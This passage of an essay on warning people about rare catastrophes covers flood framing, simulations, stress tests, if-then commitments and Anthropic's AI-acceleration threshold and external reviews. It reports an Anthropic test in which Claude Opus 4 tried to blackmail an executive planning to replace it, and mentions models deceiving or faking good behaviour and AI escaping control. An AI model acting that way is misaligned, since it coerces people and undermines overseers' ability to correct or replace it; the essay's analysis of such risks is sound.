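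Researchers have since tested the method on floods. Carmen Keller, Michael Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher found in 2006 that people perceived more danger when they read the risk of a flood over a period such as 30 years than over one year. Shereen Chaudhry, Michael Hand and Howard Kunreuther ran six experiments with real money for *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (2020). Seeing the risk over a longer period still encouraged people to protect themselves after they had made the choice repeatedly and seen the results, even though harmless results usually make people bolder. The effect was weaker when the period was very long, because people paid less attention to the size of the probability.

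An honest restatement of a 1% yearly risk as 26% over 30 years also has to give the cost over 30 years. Protection that costs 10 a year costs 300 over that period, and a seller who mentions the 26% but not the 300 is misleading people. An opponent can also mislead them by describing the risk as only about 0.003% a day. For a new technology, nobody knows that the yearly risk is constant, so the 30-year figure rests mostly on a guess.

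### Practising a loss

If people neglect rare disasters because they have never experienced one, a simulation could supply that experience, but only if it covers enough years. When a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, 30 years simulated at that rate will contain none 74% of the time, the same as 30 real years. The simulation has to cover about 300 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

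Accurate simulations can also encourage risk-taking. In *Rare Disaster Information Can Increase Risk-Taking* (2016), Ben Newell and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between safer and riskier options in a simulated world. People who also received reports of the disasters they had avoided took more risks, probably because the reports made it obvious how rare disasters were.

Designers can instead build simulations in which the disaster always happens. Jantsje Mol, Wouter Botzen and Julia Blasch put people through a flood in virtual reality, and these people then spent more on flood protection in an investment game than people who had not seen it. People can learn how bad floods are from a simulation like this, but they still need to be told how likely floods are, because the simulated flood always arrives.

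### Assuming it has already happened

Scenario exercises avoid arguments about odds by starting after the disaster has begun. The organiser announces that the power has failed and asks how the hospital will keep running, so participants can plan without having to believe that it will fail. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026) notes that the banking sector has suggested planning on the assumption that "disruptions will happen", and that other critical industries are starting to do the same.

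McMillan and colleagues' review covers 109 papers. Its main finding is that planners know a good deal about responding to rare disasters after they strike, but seldom use this knowledge in training and strategy beforehand. Many official risk registers rank dangers by likelihood and impact, which can give a rare catastrophe the same rank as a frequent nuisance. The most developed work on resilience, meaning how well a system copes with disruption whatever the cause, concerns electricity networks. The review gives no estimate of how much exercises or stress tests reduce losses. McMillan and colleagues also let the experts who wrote each part choose and add papers, so the 109 aren't a representative sample.

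In October 2016, Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus, and officials concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. The exercise did not oblige anyone to fund its 22 recommendations, and the government had completed fewer than half of them when COVID-19 arrived.

American bank regulators had more power. In 2009 they calculated how the 19 largest banks would fare in a deeper recession, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Even so, a stress test covers only the disasters its designers think of. The Federal Reserve's main crisis scenario for 2022 had interest rates falling, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed the next year after they rose. (The bank was too small for that year's test.)

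In the worked example, an exercise can improve the estimates of L, r and C, but it can't provide p. Someone will ask for p as soon as the exercise leads to a proposal that costs money.

### Frightening people honestly

A dangerous technology can be demonstrated live, without a simulation, and fear changes behaviour. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, totalling more than 27,000 people, and found that frightening messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people what to do.

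The objection to frightening demonstrations is that fear can persuade people just as well when the danger is false. If a demonstration would look equally alarming whether or not the danger was real, it frightens the audience without teaching them anything, which is manipulation even if the presenter is sincere.

In 2025 Anthropic gave several AI models control of email accounts at a fictional company. Claude Opus 4 discovered that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it, and in one version of the test it tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Anthropic said it had built the scenario to leave the model few other options and knew of no such case in real use. The experiment is still informative, because a model could have refused. But someone who hears only "AI blackmails its boss" and later learns about the set-up may feel duped and discount the next demonstration, even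 a better one. A description of the set-up therefore belongs in the first sentence of any account of the test. Publishing the number of attempts and letting an outsider run the test would also help.

### Making a warning easier to trust

An outside evaluator helps only if the company can't hide unfavourable reviews. Suppose each evaluator has a 10% chance of missing a real danger. If a company secretly hires ten and publishes only a favourable review, it has a 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65% chance of getting one to publish. If the public knows about every review, people can treat an unpublished one as a warning.

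Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it, but removed nothing. Anthropic did redact METR's later assessment, but METR could reveal this, and it published a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds rules about who may carry out its formal external reviews. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone there. These rules cover financial and personal ties, but wanting to be invited back also gives reviewers a reason to soften their criticism.

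Published forecasts let listeners check a source's judgement as well as its motives. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who worries about AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's later estimate was about 2, so he had not exaggerated. Such a record doesn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasts of extinction, but people who give warnings could publish what they expect to see in the meantime and what they don't know.

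Disclosing an interest is easier, but it can make matters worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. Their listeners had reason to discount the advice but didn't know by how much. They discounted it too little, and their guesses were further off than those of listeners who didn't know about the conflict.

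It may be easier to choose measures that are useful even if the warning is false. If preparation brings a benefit B in any case, the earlier condition becomes

p × r × L + B > C + (1 − p) × D.

With the standard numbers and D = 20, a listener who dreads being fooled will prepare if B is above 14. If B covers the whole cost, she loses nothing when the warning proves false, so D should shrink too. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records in case of an AI-run cyberattack, for example, can also use them after a burst pipe. But the measures with the most everyday uses are often not the ones that matter most in a catastrophe. Offline records would not help stop an AI system from escaping human control.

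### If X, then Y

People who can't agree whether a danger is real may still agree on what would convince them. Holden Karnofsky proposed basing policy on such agreement in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A typical commitment is that if an AI model can help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must delay release until it has safeguards against that use. People can support this commitment without agreeing that such a model is coming soon. In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky (2024) considered which capabilities should trigger these commitments.

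Karnofsky gave the idea its best-known form, but the news site Transformer also credits it to METR, the researcher Paul Christiano and the British government. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023. By the time of Karnofsky's first paper, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published similar frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he is an interested source too.

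To see why a sceptic might sign, take one person who thinks the danger has a 1% chance of being real and another who thinks 20%. With the standard costs, preparing now is worth −7 to the first and 50 to the second. Now suppose they agree to prepare only if a certain test result appears. It would appear in time in 60% of cases if the danger is real, and by mistake in 10% of cases if it isn't. The agreement is worth

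p × 0.6 × 290 − (1 − p) × 0.1 × 10,

which is about 0.8 to the sceptic and 34 to the worried person. Both do better than with no agreement, although the worried person would rather start today.

### Anthropic's November statement

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic can meet it by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other way is to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would have had without much help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling and that further acceleration is likely. If AI would normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, at twice the rate it would improve 81-fold (9 × 9).

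Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the company's position changed as it prepared to sell shares:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| August | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | It might not identify a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This has already happened once, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably doesn't meet the threshold |
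| 10 November | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading.

Acting on expectations lets people prepare before there is visible proof. Test scores measure finished models, so by the time they show a faster trend, the research behind it is over. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations doubted it. If it had, the company announced it almost four months late. At the 3-month doubling time used earlier as an illustration, a capability would more than double in that time.

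But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation. Cotra used METR's measurements of past progress to conclude on 6 November that the threshold looked already crossed, and anyone can argue with her reasoning. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and its forecasts were among the material it redacted from METR's report. A reader who suspects a sales pitch has little evidence against that suspicion except that the company put the statement in a legal filing and, as far as Zinner could find, didn't announce it anywhere else.

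Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. It planned instead to pursue ambitious security research, keep comprehensive records of its AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. The policy also requires outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model over the threshold. But if only future models are over the threshold, the policy, read literally, does not yet require outside review of any report.

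Then, on 30 November, the company took the more costly step of pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It isn't clear whether the threshold prompted this. Pausing releases also doesn't by itself stop a company from using new models in its own research, which is where the acceleration comes from.

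### Late, moved or unmeasured triggers

A critic on the forum LessWrong, replying to *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, asks whether the plan is to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". The danger is that the test result comes too late. In the example above, if it appears in time in only 20% of real cases instead of 60%, the agreement is worth about 11 to the worried person instead of 34, and slightly less than nothing to the sceptic. Setting the trigger earlier helps, but it also causes more false alarms, so the sceptic may refuse to sign.

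Companies can also change the conditions that are supposed to trigger a pause. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes promises people might have made in 2020, such as to pause if AI appeared to deceive people or to fake good behaviour. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. This is a fair warning about how standards drift, although nobody made that promise and some of the behaviour may be less dangerous than it sounded in 2020.

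Anthropic's own record is better evidence. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model only if the model was well short of the relevant threshold or the stronger safeguards were in place. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if safety fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone at Anthropic, says the company had always reserved the right to revise its promises if others didn't make similar ones. That is a good defence against a charge of deceit, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many people thought.

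Anthropic revised the acceleration threshold in April and again in July. The July change made clear that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The change is defensible because the threshold is supposed to detect a runaway process. But a company that can reword its own threshold four months before meeting it is asking for a lot of trust. A regulator or another outside body could control the wording instead, and Anthropic's policy recommends that kind of third-party governance for the whole industry.

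A trigger also fails if nobody can measure whether it has been met. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. By METR's calculation, one of Anthropic's private indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2, but METR's own range of estimates was far too wide to tell the two apart. Developers may also measure the wrong thing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) objected that Anthropic's argument in its previous risk report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

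One way to deal with poor measurements is to reverse the burden of proof, so that safeguards apply unless a developer can show that its model is well below the threshold. Anthropic adopted a version of this in October 2024. This approach requires caution when a model's capabilities are uncertain, but it also produces more false alarms.

### Rules that don't wait for belief

Seat belts also show that a law can get people to protect themselves even if they haven't worked out their lifetime risk. In 1984, when New York became the first American state to require seat belt use, about 14% of drivers in the government's surveys wore a belt. By 1987, many other states had similar laws and the figure was 42%.

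Compulsory insurance works in a similar way. Since 1982, French home insurance has had to include cover for natural disasters, paid for through a standard surcharge. Nearly every household therefore has it, including those that never think about floods. A law that binds everyone also removes the fear of being the only one to pay, but someone has to enforce it. Turkey made earthquake insurance compulsory for most homes in 2000, and more than two decades later only about half of those homes were insured.

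Building codes protect even people who move in long after the last disaster. Florida introduced a stricter statewide code after Hurricane Andrew destroyed tens of thousands of homes in 1992. Kevin Simmons, Jeffrey Czajkowski and James Done estimated in 2018 that the code had reduced wind losses by as much as 72% and saved about $6 for every $1 it cost. Codes also depend on enforcement. Turkey had a modern code when earthquakes killed more than 50,000 people there in February 2023, but many builders had ignored it and the government had granted amnesties for illegal construction.

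Legislators wrote the Florida and Turkish rules after disasters that everyone had seen, so making preparation compulsory doesn't remove the demand for visible proof. But supporters have to convince a majority of legislators only once, while they still remember the disaster, rather than convince every household every year. If the danger isn't real, everyone pays for the false alarm, including those who recognized it as one.

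Writing a building code also takes engineers who know how to keep a roof on. Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which suggests that nobody could write the equivalent rule for it. Legislators could still require the records, tests and outside access that Casper and his colleagues propose, which would at least make triggers harder to miss.
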